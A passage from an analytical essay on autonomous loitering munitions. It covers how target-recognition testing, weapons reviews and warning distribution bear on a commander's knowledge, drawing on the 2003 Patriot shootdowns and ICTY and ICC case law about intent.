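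Shaya also examined gaps in the training data. The network was trained on images of 30 vehicle types taken at the steep angle used in the test, but its images of the other 10 types were all taken at a much shallower angle. It correctly identified just 9.0% of the steep-angle images of those 10 types and labelled 89.5% as one of the other 30. The network had to choose one of the 40 types, but a weapon's designers could add an "unknown" category. Without one, a munition whose training data included no images of the local buses from above might confidently classify them as another type of vehicle.

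Because a radar's angle is always known, Shaya suggests that software should pass an image to a human analyst when that angle is too far from the nearest one in the training data. Reviewers could turn this into a condition of use by limiting the angles from which the munition may attack.

Tests on real military footage also give reason for caution. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detection software on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The footage included tanks such as the T-72. Only the project's partners had access to it, so none of the software could have trained on it. The software had to find people and vehicles but did not have to distinguish between types of vehicle, such as tanks and buses.

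The best model scored 29.3% for *average precision*, a measure that rewards software for finding objects, avoiding false alarms and outlining each object correctly. On a stricter version of the measure, no model scored above 10% for small objects seen from the air, which a loitering munition has to find. These scores are not error rates, and some were low partly because the software's outline left out a tank's gun barrel. The models also had no military training. The results are therefore better evidence against adapting civilian software without new training than of how fielded weapons perform.

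Liezenga and colleagues also gave the models extra training on civilian drone footage, which improved their results from the air and worsened them from the ground. A software update can likewise improve a weapon's performance in some conditions and worsen it in others. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, retrained the final layer of an image-recognition model on a few pictures of each of 18 kinds of military vehicle. Its accuracy on clear images rose from 55.6% to 88.0%. When they covered the images with increasing amounts of artificial snow, the retrained model kept an average of 36% of its clear-image accuracy, compared with 54% before retraining.

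Multiplying the figures together puts the model's average accuracy in snow at about 30% before the retraining and 32% after it, a gain of about two points, compared with 32 points on clear images. The experiment was small, with roughly 50 pictures of each vehicle and a single run of each evaluation, but it illustrates why testing an update only in clear weather is not enough. The old snow results no longer describe the weapon, and the new results don't cover snow. The Department of Defense's manual adds that engineers may compress software to fit it onto a weapon, so testers must consider whether the compressed version behaves differently from the original.

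Testing in one place can also make a State choose the wrong product. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared software for spotting landmines from drones and ground robots, and found that the ranking of the detectors changed at a new location.

Enemies make prediction harder still because they can choose conditions that defeat the weapon. Predicting from a 2% error rate means assuming that difficult scenes turn up by chance, but an enemy who learns which scenes confuse the munition can create them, for example by placing decoy tanks next to houses. The manual requires testers to include *evasion*, meaning deliberate attempts to deceive the AI, but they can try only the tricks they think of. A good result against ten decoys is therefore weak evidence of how the weapon will respond to a different one.

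*New capabilities in warfare* (2013), an article on weapons reviews, cites an American task force that reported in 2008 that automatic target recognition had worked in the laboratory but proved unreliable on real data. Because this problem is already known, a State that tests its munition only on an uncluttered range would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a higher error rate in war.

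### Simulation, range trials and combat data

Simulation lets testers run the munition's software through thousands of simulated streets, including scenes too dangerous to stage. More runs give a more precise answer about the simulated world, but they don't correct errors in the model, such as buses that reflect heat like lorries. The Department of Defense's guidebook calls the difference between simulated and actual conditions the "reality gap", and advises testers to use simulation to complement live trials, not replace them. Testers should also compare simulated results with live data, looking at variation as well as averages.

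Range trials give the strongest evidence about the conditions they cover, because they use real sensors, weather and vehicles, and the testers know what each vehicle was. However, they are expensive, so there are few of them, and they usually take place on the State's own land with vehicles that its forces could obtain. Testers also cannot send occupied vehicles, such as a bus full of passengers, across a live range.

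Combat data come from the real environment, but often nobody knows what the weapon actually hit. Suppose a unit launches 100 munitions and later confirms that 39 hit armoured vehicles and one hit a bus. The rate of wrong attacks could be anywhere from 1%, if the other 60 all hit armoured vehicles, to 61%, if they all hit something else. The confirmed cases may also be unrepresentative, since units can more easily inspect targets in territory they have captured. Combat records rarely show how many civilian vehicles a munition passed over and left alone, so they usually cannot supply a false-alarm rate.

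Carmakers face a milder version of this problem. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) describes how road tests of self-driving cars changed from week to week, as routes included more U-turns or more large vehicles cut in front of the cars. The researchers re-weighted the earlier data and came within 1% of the later results. They could do this because they had detailed recordings from both periods and knew the correct results. To do the same, an army would need a complete mission log from every munition and investigators on the ground afterwards.

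The value of each kind of evidence also depends on what someone wants to prove. Thousands of error-free simulated runs are weak evidence that the munition is safe in towns. But if it repeatedly attacked buses in the simulation, that is good evidence that the testers had reason to worry, even if the simulated error rate was inaccurate. They could have ordered live trials to check. A bad simulated result is less damaging if good live trials in similar streets later contradicted it.

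### What a test report should contain

Someone who opens the report after a strike needs to work out what a reader could have expected before it. The Department of Defense's manual already requires some of what they need, including the versions of the data and software, a clear separation of real and synthetic data, and a record of unexpected outcomes. It also requires testers to hold back an independent set of test data that the developers never see. A careful report on the munition would state:

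- the exact hardware and software that the testers used, including the attack threshold;
- what counted as a trial and as an error, with the raw counts for each type of terrain;
- what each wrongly attacked object was;
- the interval around each rate, and how many different sites, vehicles and days the trials covered;
- the weather, light, angle of attack, civilian traffic and enemy countermeasures in each set of trials;
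- whether the software had trained on images from the same places;
- any trials that the testers repeated or left out, and why;
- the conditions that nobody tested; and
- the testers' explanation of the errors, or an admission that they had none.

Even an honest test report may be of little use if it omits the test conditions, the errors and what was not tested. "Reduced performance in urban terrain" could mean that the munition misses a few tanks or that it attacks buses. A more useful report would read: "In 60 trials in six towns, in dry weather, the munition attacked the wrong object 9 times (95% interval 7% to 27%). Three of the objects were buses. We do not know why. We did not test it in rain or against decoys." This would not prove that the munition would fail in rain, but a commander who had read it and launched in a downpour could not later claim that the tests had shown the weapon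 to be reliable in those conditions.

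## How test and review findings reach the person who deploys the weapon

The commander in the bus case probably never saw the munition's test report. Commanders work from manuals, training courses and briefings, so the report's warning about towns affects what this commander knew only if some of it was passed on through them.

### From the test range to the mission briefing

The people who write each document along the way leave out whatever they think their readers can do without. The warning about the munition might shrink like this:

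| Stage | What it contains about the munition | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | 9 wrong attacks in 60 town trials (95% interval 7% to 27%), three of them on buses; cause unknown; no trials in rain or against decoys | Nothing yet |
| Legal opinion | "Error rate of 15% in towns. Approve for open country only." | The interval, the buses and the untested conditions |
| Manual | "Not recommended for built-up areas." | The figure and the reason; a limit has become advice |
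| Training course | Simulated attacks on tanks in open fields | Any experience of a wrong attack |
| Rules of engagement (orders on when and against whom forces may use force) | "Units may attack enemy armour anywhere in the sector." | The link between weapon and terrain |
| Legal adviser | Confirmation that armoured vehicles are lawful targets | The question of whether this weapon can find them in a town |
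| Mission briefing | "Loitering munitions available against armour." | Everything except the type of target |

Nobody in this chain has lied, and some findings have to be left out because an officer planning ten missions cannot read ten test reports. Massingham and McKenzie accept in *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial* that not everyone who deploys a weapon will have full access to the review information. They think how much each level of command should receive depends on the weapon, the risk and the intended use.

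A commander needs any fact that might change the decision to launch, but can do without the statistical method. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) lists what commanders must know before they rely on AI to make targeting decisions, including how many people or objects of doubtful status are in the area, how well the system distinguishes military targets from civilian ones, and how far its designers have made it hold back in ambiguous cases. A usable warning about the munition would fit into one sentence: "In towns it attacks the wrong object about one time in seven, and that object is sometimes a bus."

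An omission probably does the most damage in the manual, because trainers, legal advisers and briefing officers all rely on it. A legal adviser who reads "not recommended" has little reason to ask for the opinion behind it.

Warnings can also fail to reach the people who need them because the experts who know about a fault misjudge how soldiers use the weapon. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot air defence system failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that the Patriot's computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Technical specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

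### A record of who received what

Massingham and McKenzie want armed forces to document how they distribute review information and to make those documents available to investigators. For the munition, a useful distribution record would show:

- which edition of the manual and the conditions of use the unit held on the day of the strike, and when it arrived;
- who received it, by name, and who passed it on to the commander;
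- what training the commander and operators had completed, when, on which software version, and whether it included wrong attacks and aborts;
- which documents the legal adviser had, and what the adviser recommended;
- what the briefing officer told the commander; and
- any later warning or correction, with the date it reached the unit.

The dates matter most when a document changes. Suppose the ministry adds the 15% figure to the manual on 1 May, the commander launches on 10 May, and the new edition reaches the unit on 20 May. An investigator who has only the current manual will think that the commander ignored a warning. With the dates, the investigator can instead ask why an urgent warning took 19 days to reach the unit.

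A signature for a 300-page manual proves receipt, but it is weak evidence that the signer knew a particular line of it. A simulator record showing that the commander watched the munition dive at a bus in a training town would be much stronger evidence of knowledge. Whether such a record also helps to prove intent is a separate question.

### Two allied aircraft shot down in 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the official inquiries offer a rare public view of how warnings fail to reach the people who need them. Because the dead were allied airmen, these were not war crimes cases, but they raise the same questions about what crews knew. In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

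In its guidance, the Army originally told units not to use the Patriot's automatic mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s. Its designers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but the Patriot operates in a lower and more crowded sky. In 1991, crews used automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control each step, and the Army came to trust it. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of relying on automation and urged system and training developers to be cautious, but he "got nowhere".

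On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The operators had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

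The inquiry board found eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many models from around the world, and the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado also had a fault in its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly. The battery lacked one set of IFF codes, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board described the battery's operation as "autonomous", meaning that it had poor links to its headquarters, not that the weapon chose targets by itself.

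On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) described the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery reported the jet as an Iraqi missile, a command centre wrongly labelled its path as a missile track, and a second battery then made the same mistake.

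Hawley adds that commanders had put the launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado, to give themselves a second look before firing, but had left the batteries in automatic mode. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. The director did not know or did not remember that the first available launcher would then fire by itself.

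People in the Army and its test programme had known about several of the faults for years. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the poor performance of the encrypted IFF (identification friend or foe) system was "not exactly a surprise", because units had seen it in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. *Machine Failing* quotes Paul Scharre as saying that testers had identified the risk that the Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody corrected it or included it in operator training.

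| Fault | What people knew before the war | What crews had learned |
|---|---|---|
| The computer might take an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile | Testers had found this risk | Their training left it out |
| IFF often failed to identify friendly aircraft | Units had seen this in many exercises | To trust the system's software |
| Automatic mode coped badly with ambiguous situations | The original guidance advised against the mode, and Hawley had warned about it in 1992 | To react quickly, engage early and trust the system |
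| Radar interference could create false missile tracks | This was harder to foresee, though similar incidents had occurred in tests | To recognise generic threats, with little attention to false alarms |

Nobody was punished for either loss. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that Central Command had found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Central Command officials blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed IFF transponder, but five of the British board's eight factors concerned the Patriot's software, rules, training or procedures.

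According to Hawley, an Army board in the F/A-18 case recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley also thought the reprimand was undeserved, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. That is a good reason to excuse the crews, but not the people who designed their training. The published British and American summaries do not identify who left the known fault out of the course.

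### Automation bias and what a trained operator "knew"

*Automation bias* means relying too readily on a machine's output. The lawyer Nema Milaninia, whom West quotes, describes it as favouring automated results "irrespective of the error rates". An operator who knows the error rate may therefore still trust the system when it identifies a target.

The Patriot's record shows how an operator can have accurate information about a weapon and still trust it too much. Over the whole campaign, the batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18% of the engagements were wrong. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, and the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. An instructor could truthfully have told crews that the system almost never mistook a friendly aircraft for a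 missile, but crews would have been seriously wrong to conclude that a track labelled as a missile was almost certainly a missile.

The F/A-18's loss also shows how matching reports from different machines can mislead operators. Central Command found that the reports made operators "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile. *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology physicist Theodore Postol, suggests a possible cause. When two similar radars track one aircraft in the same operating mode, it argues, their pulses can create a false missile target. If this is right, the second radar helped cause the mistake that it seemed to confirm. Operators would have needed to know about this fault to realise that the matching reports were weak evidence of a real missile.

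The statement "the operator knew the weapon's limits" can mean that the operator could have stated them in an exam, or that the operator suspected, at the time, that this target might be one of the weapon's mistakes. A training certificate supports only the first claim. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, reserve the term "positive human control" for firing decisions that rest on conscious problem-solving rather than "uncritical acquiescence" in what the system recommends, so a person can press the button without exercising positive human control.

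Operators who have practised on false alarms have a much weaker excuse than operators whose instructors told them to trust the software. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of the Patriot with the Navy's use of its Aegis combat system to show that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways. After 2003, the Army included incidents like the two losses in its training and taught crews to question the Patriot's classifications.

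Training has limits, however. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the losses described the job of watching the system as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and spotting its rare mistakes.

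Automation bias is a weaker excuse for the commander in the bus case than for a Patriot crew. The crew had a minute to doubt a particular track on a screen, whereas the commander could decide before launch whether this munition should search a town. The excuse would be stronger for a commander whose planning software had recommended the town, or for an operator who had seconds to abort while the screen labelled the bus an armoured vehicle.

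### What a mission log adds

Distribution and training records show what people learned before the mission, and the mission log shows what information they had during it. For the munition, the log should include the software version, the search area, the attack threshold, every warning on the commander's screen, and the time and content of each response. If the planning software displayed "Terrain outside approved conditions" and the commander clicked "Proceed", an investigator doesn't have to guess whether the manual's limits on terrain reached the unit.

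The two accounts of the F/A-18's loss differ on what the command centre ordered. According to Central Command's summary, as the Washington Post reported it, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, it ordered only that the launchers be made ready, and the system, in automatic mode, then fired the missiles. A log of each battery's mode, each launcher's status and each button press would show whether a person fired them. A voice recording would show what the director ordered, but the director's intention would still have to be inferred. The Defense Science Board observed that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents.

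The Tornado investigators had better evidence, including the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both countries. They established that the battery had working encrypted IFF equipment but lacked the other codes. They concluded that a power failure had probably silenced the Tornado's IFF, and that the cockpit might not have displayed such a failure to the crew. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended a modification so that every type of failure would trigger the cockpit warning. A log can also protect a commander if it shows that the equipment gave no warning.

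Investigators also have to be able to read the data. In its *Twenty-First Report*, the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said the Tornado report came out late partly because it was difficult to obtain American technical data in a format compatible with British systems.

A munition destroys its own memory when it explodes, so it should transmit its sensor images and target classifications before impact. Even if the radio link fails, the launch station can keep a record of the settings and warnings, which are the most useful entries for judging what the commander knew.

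A log still cannot show that anyone took a warning seriously. Suppose the commander dismissed the terrain warning in two seconds. That looks like indifference if the warning had never appeared before. But if the software's outdated map had triggered it on each of the previous 40 launches, all in open country, the commander had good reason to think it meant nothing. Investigators therefore need the logs of the earlier launches as well as the log of the strike on the bus.

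## How a court could use review records for or against the deployer

Even if investigators have the whole file on the munition, including the test report, the legal opinion with its conditions of use, the distribution record and the mission logs, judges must still use records about a weapon to reach a finding about a person. Massingham and McKenzie (2021) argue in *Testing knowledge* that the duty to review new weapons can help judges do this, even under the ICC's high threshold for guilt.

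### From the test report to the accused

Their argument has five steps:

1. To convict someone at the ICC, a prosecutor must prove that the accused meant the unlawful result or was virtually certain of it, and so must show what the accused knew about how the weapon worked.
2. Weapons reviews produce that information.
3. Armed forces can document how they distribute it and make those documents available to investigators.
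4. The documents identify the information the commander had, which bears directly on knowledge and intent.
5. The review record may therefore be evidence that the deployer acted consistently with IHL, or that the deployer did not.

The claim about the ICC's threshold is broadly correct as a matter of law, but the threshold makes the record more useful to the defence than to the prosecutor. If guilt requires near certainty, a test report alone can incriminate a commander only if it predicts that the weapon will almost always go wrong, and reviewers would be unlikely to approve such a weapon. Massingham and McKenzie accept part of this, since they think prosecution would be very difficult if a weapon had learned on its own to override a ban on targeting civilians.

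The claim that reviews produce the information is partly legal and partly factual. Massingham and McKenzie expect a review of an AWS to cover its predictability, any evidence of self-learning, and its failure rate, which they would expect for any weapon. A conscientious State would do all this, but Article 36 does not require testers to count how many buses the weapon attacks. The claim is weakest for the narrow kind of review, which can leave out the error rate in towns.

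The claim about distribution is factual, but for now it is closer to a recommendation. Massingham and McKenzie write that the way armed forces distribute the information "needs to be documented", which is not evidence that they document it. Gaps in the paperwork are also ambiguous, since an empty line in a unit's register may mean that the warning never came or that a clerk forgot to enter it.

In a trial, the inference most open to challenge is that the commander knew what was in the review records they had. The judges have to decide what that particular commander knew on a particular day.

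The conclusion has a legal weakness, because conduct inconsistent with IHL is not always a war crime. Massingham and McKenzie also say that the lawfulness of using a weapon depends on its features, its technical capabilities and "its use in the circumstances prevailing at the time", which reviewers cannot know in advance.

A review record can therefore be good evidence of the risk the accused knew about, but judges need other evidence to decide why the accused took that risk. Judges at the ICTY faced a similar problem with weapons much cruder than the munition, and in two cases they treated a weapon's inaccuracy as evidence of its user's intent.

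### The rockets fired at Zagreb

Milan Martić was president of a self-declared Serb republic in Croatia. After Croatian forces attacked part of its territory, he ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb, the Croatian capital, on 2 and 3 May 1995. The attacks killed seven people and injured at least 214. The trial judges convicted him of attacking civilians, among other crimes (ICTY, 2007).

The defence argued that Zagreb contained military targets, including the Ministry of Defence and an airport. Martić's army reported firing at both and at the presidential palace. Of the three, it hit only the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park. The judges thought the presence of military targets in the city was irrelevant because of the weapon Martić had chosen.

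The M-87 Orkan is an unguided rocket, and each one fired at Zagreb scattered bomblets over about two hectares. Crews fired them from 47 to 51 kilometres away, at the limit of the rocket's range, where it could miss by about 1,000 metres in any direction. One expert calculated that rockets fired from 49 kilometres would land within an ellipse of 972 by 1,032 metres. Even if those figures are the ellipse's full width and length, it covers some 79 hectares, about 40 times the area one rocket's bomblets could cover.

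The judges found that the Orkan, given its characteristics and the firing range "in this specific instance", could not hit specific targets, and that Martić knew what it would do to the city. They reasoned that a court may infer a direct attack on civilians from the indiscriminate character of the weapon, and concluded that he had wilfully made the civilian population the object of the attack.

The finding about Martić's knowledge is the weakest part of this reasoning, at least for the first day. The judges found that those involved knew the Orkan's effects by 2 May, but they cited their own account of the shelling rather than a manual or firing table that Martić had read. The expert had said that the consequences were easy to work out, but accepted that not everyone was familiar with them. Martić was a former interior minister, not an artillery officer. A review record that he had signed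 would have supplied the missing evidence of his knowledge. No such record was needed for the second day, because news coverage of the first attack had put the rocket's effects beyond doubt.

The court also had Martić's own statements. In October 1994 he told the American ambassador that attacking Zagreb was an option, and the ambassador warned him that this would be a crime. After the attacks, Martić said on the radio that he had ordered them in retaliation. The judges relied mainly on such statements to find that he had given the order. In finding that he intended to attack civilians, they stressed the weapon and his knowledge of its effects. A commander with no record of threats would still be in a better position than Martić, even if he had used the same rocket.

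Martić failed to overturn these findings on appeal in 2008. In a passage reproduced in the ICRC's *Rule 61 Decision*, the appeal judges held that it was irrelevant whether his forces had another rocket system. That makes sense if the question is whether the Orkan could be aimed at all. Alternatives matter more when judges ask whether a risk was justified, as they would in the bus case.

The judgment is of limited use against the commander who launched the munition, for two reasons. On the murder charges, the trial judges found it enough that Martić knew death was a "probable" consequence, a lower standard than the ICC's virtual certainty. The munition is also far more discriminating than an Orkan fired from 50 kilometres, since it attacked the right kind of object in 85% of its town trials. The prosecutor could borrow the phrase "in this specific instance" to argue that a weapon that can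 find targets in one setting may be unable to do so in another. But the prosecutor would then need evidence about the street the munition searched, not just the average for towns.

### The air bombs dropped on Sarajevo

In 1994, General Dragomir Milošević took command of the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo. His forces attached rockets to aircraft bombs and launched them at the city from improvised ramps on trucks. Witnesses quoted in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Dragomir Milošević* (2007) said that crews could aim these modified air bombs only at a general area. A United Nations observer estimated that one could land a kilometre from its target, although the bombs flew less than eight kilometres. An officer testifying for the defence also called them "completely inaccurate".

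Ordinary military paperwork played a part in the conviction. Several witnesses said they had never heard of modified air bombs, or did not know whether anyone had launched them from the ground. The judges found extensive documents to the contrary, including a brigade's June 1995 request for 90 rocket engines and a July order from the corps commander telling brigades to issue air bombs. None of these papers measured the weapon's accuracy, but they showed who had it and who handled the requests. Supply records for the munition could likewise disprove a commander's claim to have known nothing about it.

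SENSE's *Modified to Suit VRS Needs* reported that Milomir Soja, an engineer who had worked on one of the launchers, told the court that the bombs were inaccurate and unreliable. The trial judges found that the corps knew this and that Milošević had been "playing with the lives of the civilians in Sarajevo". They treated his repeated use of the bombs as a reason for a heavier sentence.

The trial judges convicted General Milosevic of murder, inhumane acts and terror, a war crime that requires the specific intent to spread fear among civilians. The appeal judges later held that it was reasonable to consider the indiscriminate nature of the attacks when deciding whether he had that intent (ICTY, 2009). They cut his sentence from 33 to 29 years because he had been receiving medical treatment in Belgrade during the shelling of August 1995, according to SENSE's *General Milosevic's Sentence Reduced*.

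The judges could draw a strong inference partly because they thought the bombs served no military purpose. When a commander repeatedly fires such a weapon into a city, there are few innocent explanations. A munition that targets armoured vehicles has an obvious military purpose, so a court would find it much harder to treat the choice of weapon alone as evidence of an attack on civilians.

Accuracy can also be evidence of intent. The Case Matrix Network, which compiles guidance for people working on war crimes cases, lists evidence that can help prove that someone meant to attack civilians, including the distance to the victim, the light, a clear line of sight and equipment that makes accurate fire easier. A sniper who hits a child at close range in daylight probably meant to do so. A person who fires a rocket that can miss by a kilometre into a crowded city has at least accepted that it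 may hit anyone there. The invented munition lies between these extremes. It is accurate enough that a commander could sincerely expect it to find a tank, but it makes enough mistakes that a wrecked bus does not prove that anyone meant to hit it.

### The 200-metre standard

Judges can also misread an attack if they guess how accurate a weapon is. The Croatian general Ante Gotovina commanded forces in Operation Storm, the August 1995 offensive that retook Serb-held territory. In 2011 the ICTY convicted him, partly because it found that his artillery had unlawfully shelled four towns, including Knin.

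The trial judges inferred what the gunners had aimed at from where the shells landed. In a passage reproduced in the ICRC's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, the appeal judges explained that the trial judges had assumed any shell landing within 200 metres of a military target was deliberately aimed at it, and had treated every impact further away as evidence of an unlawful attack.

The appeal judges unanimously rejected this method in 2012. According to the ICTY's *Judgement Summary*, the trial judgment did not indicate that any evidence suggested a 200-metre margin of error. The trial judges had not explained how they arrived at this figure, which was "not linked to any evidence", as quoted in the International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač*. The appeal judges then quashed the convictions by three votes to two.

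The choice of margin considerably changed how many shells could be linked to military targets. According to *Gotovina defence*, a tportal news report on the appeal, Gotovina's lawyers said that the trial judges' own approach linked 95% of the shells to such targets. With a margin of 400 metres, which the lawyers described as the prosecution's position, only 13 of at least 1,205 shells would have fallen outside it. These are the defence's figures, but they illustrate how the same shell can look like evidence of a crime under one margin and an ordinary miss under another.

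A careful review record could supply the measured error rate that the *Gotovina* trial judges lacked. Suppose a commander launches 20 munitions in towns and five attack the wrong object. If judges assumed without evidence that a 5% error rate was normal, they would calculate that five or more errors happen by chance in only about one campaign in 390, and might suspect that somebody had aimed at civilians. If the review's tests had measured a 15% error rate, five or more errors would happen in about one campaign in six, which would support the commander's explanation that these were ordinary errors.

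The same report could also make an innocent explanation less plausible if 12 of the 20 munitions attacked the wrong object. Even if the true error rate were 26.6%, the highest that fits the test results reasonably well, at least that many errors would occur only about once in 600 campaigns. But this would not prove an intent to attack civilians, because all 20 munitions had the same software, which might have failed in the same way on local vehicles that the testers had never tried. Investigators would need the logs to find out whether somebody had changed the settings.

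The case also shows the risk of using the wrong test report. If the prosecutor produced an error rate measured in dry weather for a strike in heavy rain, the judges would again be using a number without evidence that it applied to that strike.

### How the ICC admits and weighs documents

The ICC has few technical rules on evidence. Under Article 69 of its Statute, judges may rule on a document's relevance or admissibility, taking into account how far it helps to prove something (its probative value) and any prejudice to a fair trial. They do not generally apply national rules of evidence, and no rule automatically excludes hearsay. The Court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence also forbid judges to make corroboration a legal requirement, so they could accept a single, unsupported test report, although they need not believe it.

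Article 69 requires judges to exclude evidence obtained by violating the Statute or internationally recognised human rights if the violation casts substantial doubt on the evidence's reliability, or if admitting it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings. An officer who leaked the munition's test report might break a national secrecy law, but this alone would not make the report inadmissible. Whether a State could block the report on national security grounds is a separate question.

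ICC trial judges have applied Article 69 in two ways. Some rule on each document separately. In 2010, the judges in Katanga's case examined documents for relevance, probative value and possible prejudice, and judged their reliability partly by who had produced them, when and for what purpose. Other judges accept documents as "submitted" and assess them all when they write the judgment. The ICC's appeal judges allowed this in 2018, in a case about the corruption of witnesses in Bemba's trial. Under this method, the commander's lawyers may have to answer the whole file without knowing which documents the judges trust.

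Who wrote a test report and why should usually count in favour of its reliability if it was written before the war, because the testers had no reason to incriminate a commander who had not yet used the weapon. But they may have had reasons to please the officials who wanted to buy it, so an unflattering figure may deserve more trust than a flattering one. The judges would also want the underlying data. In Dragomir Milošević's trial, a retired general testifying for the defence cited publications about air bombs without specifying which supported his findings, and the judges noted that they could not trace his conclusions to his sources. A legal opinion that calls a weapon "reliable" without test data is open to the same criticism.

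The prosecutor may need witnesses to explain the documents. Rule 68 of the Rules of Procedure and Evidence allows judges to accept a written statement from an absent witness if, among other conditions, it concerns matters other than the accused's acts and conduct. A tester's statement about error rates could meet this condition. An officer's statement that the commander heard the warning is much closer to the accused's conduct, so the prosecutor should expect to bring that officer to court for questioning.

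After admitting a document, the court must still decide what it proves. The prosecutor must prove the facts that make up the crime beyond reasonable doubt, although each document need not meet that standard on its own. Judges will often have to infer what the commander knew. In Lubanga's case, the trial judges treated a fact inferred from other evidence as proved only if no other conclusion was reasonable. If the prosecutor has only a receipt for a 300-page manual, the judges could also reasonably conclude that the commander never read the page about towns.

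The ICC prosecutor must investigate evidence of innocence as well as guilt, and disclose to the defence any evidence in the prosecution's possession that tends to show innocence. A prosecutor could not rely on the test report while withholding a distribution record indicating that the commander never received it. The judges also cannot make the commander prove that the warning never arrived, because the Statute forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused.

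### Four versions of the bus case

Even when the passenger deaths and test results are the same, the verdict can depend on where the commander launched the munition and what the commander had read. The table assumes that the commander wanted to hit armoured vehicles and that nothing outside the file suggests otherwise. "Recklessness" means the standard the ICTY applied in *Galić*.

| Version | What the record proves | What it leaves open | Under virtual certainty | Under recklessness |
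|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commander used the munition in open country, within its conditions of use | The commander knew of a risk of about 2% that the reviewers had accepted | What the commander knew about traffic that day | Acquittal | Probably acquittal |
| The commander used it in a town, after reading the warning | The commander knew that it attacked the wrong object about one time in seven, sometimes a bus | Why the commander ran the risk | Probably acquittal | Probably conviction, unless there was a pressing reason |
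| The commander used it in a town, and the warning never arrived | The army knew of the risk, but the unit's documents did not contain it | What the commander had learned in other ways | Acquittal | Probably acquittal |
| Nobody had reviewed the munition | The State had never formally assessed the weapon | How often it failed, and whether the commander knew that it was untested | Acquittal | Uncertain |

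If the munition hits a bus on a country road within the conditions of use, the review record is mainly evidence for the defence, because the commander received the instructions, followed them and had reason to expect few mistakes.

But the prosecutor should first check whether the commander stayed within the conditions. The mission log might show that the unit had lowered the attack threshold, so that the 2% no longer applied. The commander may also have known something the testers could not, such as that the road was full of families fleeing a nearby town. Under the recklessness standard, a court could convict on that knowledge even though the terrain met the conditions.

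The prosecutor has the most useful record when the commander launched despite a warning they had read. The distribution record shows that the warning arrived, the log shows that the commander dismissed a similar message before the launch, and the legal opinion shows that the reviewers ruled out towns because the munition had attacked buses there.

The prosecutor might compare the commander with Martić, who also knew about his weapon's effects and used it. The comparison fails at the ICC without more evidence that the commander wanted to hit civilians. The commander expected the munition to find armour, and the tests gave some support to that expectation. The defence could add that only three of the 60 town trials (5%) ended with an attack on a bus. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, but even the highest figure is far from virtual certainty.

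Under the recklessness standard, the defence would have to argue that the reasons for the launch justified the risk, for example that tanks were firing on a hospital and no other weapon was in range. The review record cannot establish those reasons, so investigators would need radio messages, intelligence reports and a list of the weapons available that morning. If the commander had a munition with a live camera but chose the autonomous weapon to save time, the risk would be very hard to justify, and a conviction would be likely.

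If the warning never reached the commander, the most damaging document in the previous version would help the defence. The test report shows that the danger was real, and the distribution record shows that the people who knew about it did not tell the commander. Massingham and McKenzie's method works well here because it prevents a court from assuming that an officer knew everything the army knew.

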